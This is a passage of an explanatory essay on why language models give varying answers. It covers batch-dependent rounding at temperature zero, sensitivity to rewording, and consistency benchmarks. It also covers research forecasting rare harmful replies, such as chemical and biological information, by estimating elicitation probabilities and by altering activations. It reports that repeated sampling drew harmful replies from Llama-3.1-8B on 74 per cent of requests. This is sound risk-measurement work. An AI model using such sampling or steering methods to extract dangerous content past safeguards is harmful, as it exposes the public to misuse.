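Each step meets the standard perfectly. After *a*, for instance, the only token the model writes without giving credit is *b*, which is also what it would write without the document. But the whole text fails badly, because every uncredited text is *ab*, while a model without the document writes *ab* only 1 per cent of the time. Whether the model gives credit at the second token depends on the first token, so selecting the uncredited texts also selects an unusual first token.

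Adding credits to a finished model isn't a general solution. Cohen and Zhang prove that a program that can only query the model may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text if it must leave the model's output unchanged and give little unnecessary credit. For 200 tokens, that would be around 2²⁰⁰ queries. This is a worst case under one strict definition, and approximate methods might still work well on real models. The proof concerns documents the model consults while writing, and they expect crediting training documents for individual replies to be harder.

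### Why the same question gets different answers

One reason a model answers the same question in different ways is that it draws its words at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but the answers can still differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

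The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s together first, and then adding 1,000, gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher.

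Thinking Machines found that this variation arises because the number of requests a server processes together changes, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small groups. A user's answer can therefore change depending on how many other people are using the service. Engineers often blame parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the calculations behind a reply don't depend on that order. When the researchers made the software add in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

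Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-8B seven versions of a multiple-choice maths question, all with the same meaning. The model answered B, B, A, C, A, D and D. On an easier question, it gave the same correct answer to all seven versions. Rewording probably matters most when the model is close to undecided, which would also explain why models can be so consistent on questions about values.

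*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inconsistency affects easy questions. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions.

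Occasional errors would explain much of this drop. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Still, a company that uses a model for thousands of routine tasks can expect it to fail at some of them, without knowing in advance which ones.

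### Reproducing, predicting and explaining

A developer can reproduce a reply exactly by running the same model on the same prompt with the same random draws and the same order of arithmetic. This is very useful for investigating a fault, but the developer still has to run the model to see the reply. Predicting the reply would mean working it out some other way, preferably with less computation, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

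A small model can often predict the next token of a larger one, because many tokens are obvious from the context. But a small model that predicted each token correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all 200 tokens of a reply right only about once in 30,000 attempts. The forking tokens are also likely to be among the hardest to predict, because several continuations are plausible there.

Thinking Machines can trace the split in the Feynman replies to rounding, which decided a near-tie between "Queens" and "New York City". But explaining why the model rated the two almost equally would take evidence about its training or its internal computations.

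### Forecasting rare behaviour

Sampling estimates common behaviours well but easily misses rare ones. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous reply, a test with 1,000 requests will almost certainly find none. But a service that handles a million requests a day has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one on the first day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. For each query they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply will show the behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a chance of one in 10,000. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries, *n*, increases. They found that it often follows a simple pattern:

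$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

*Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, and *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in *n* halves the exponent, and the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will halve it again, giving 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer would then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful reply about one time in ten, even if the test produced none.

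The researchers tested this mainly on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. A simpler statistical method was less accurate and more often underestimated the risk. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so they didn't count other ways of giving the same information.

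In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the probability of harmful replies with fewer samples. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect its replies, and give each one a weight that corrects for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

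They also showed that trying each request only once can miss harmful replies. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the requests.

These forecasts are least dependable when real queries differ in kind from the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar ones. Their forecasts for whole sets of unseen queries were more accurate. Jones and colleagues' method also depends heavily on which ten test queries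 happen to come out worst. They tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase.

Developers also have to decide which behaviour to measure before they can forecast how often it will occur. Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI could have estimated how often the model mentioned goblins, but nobody had a reason to measure this.
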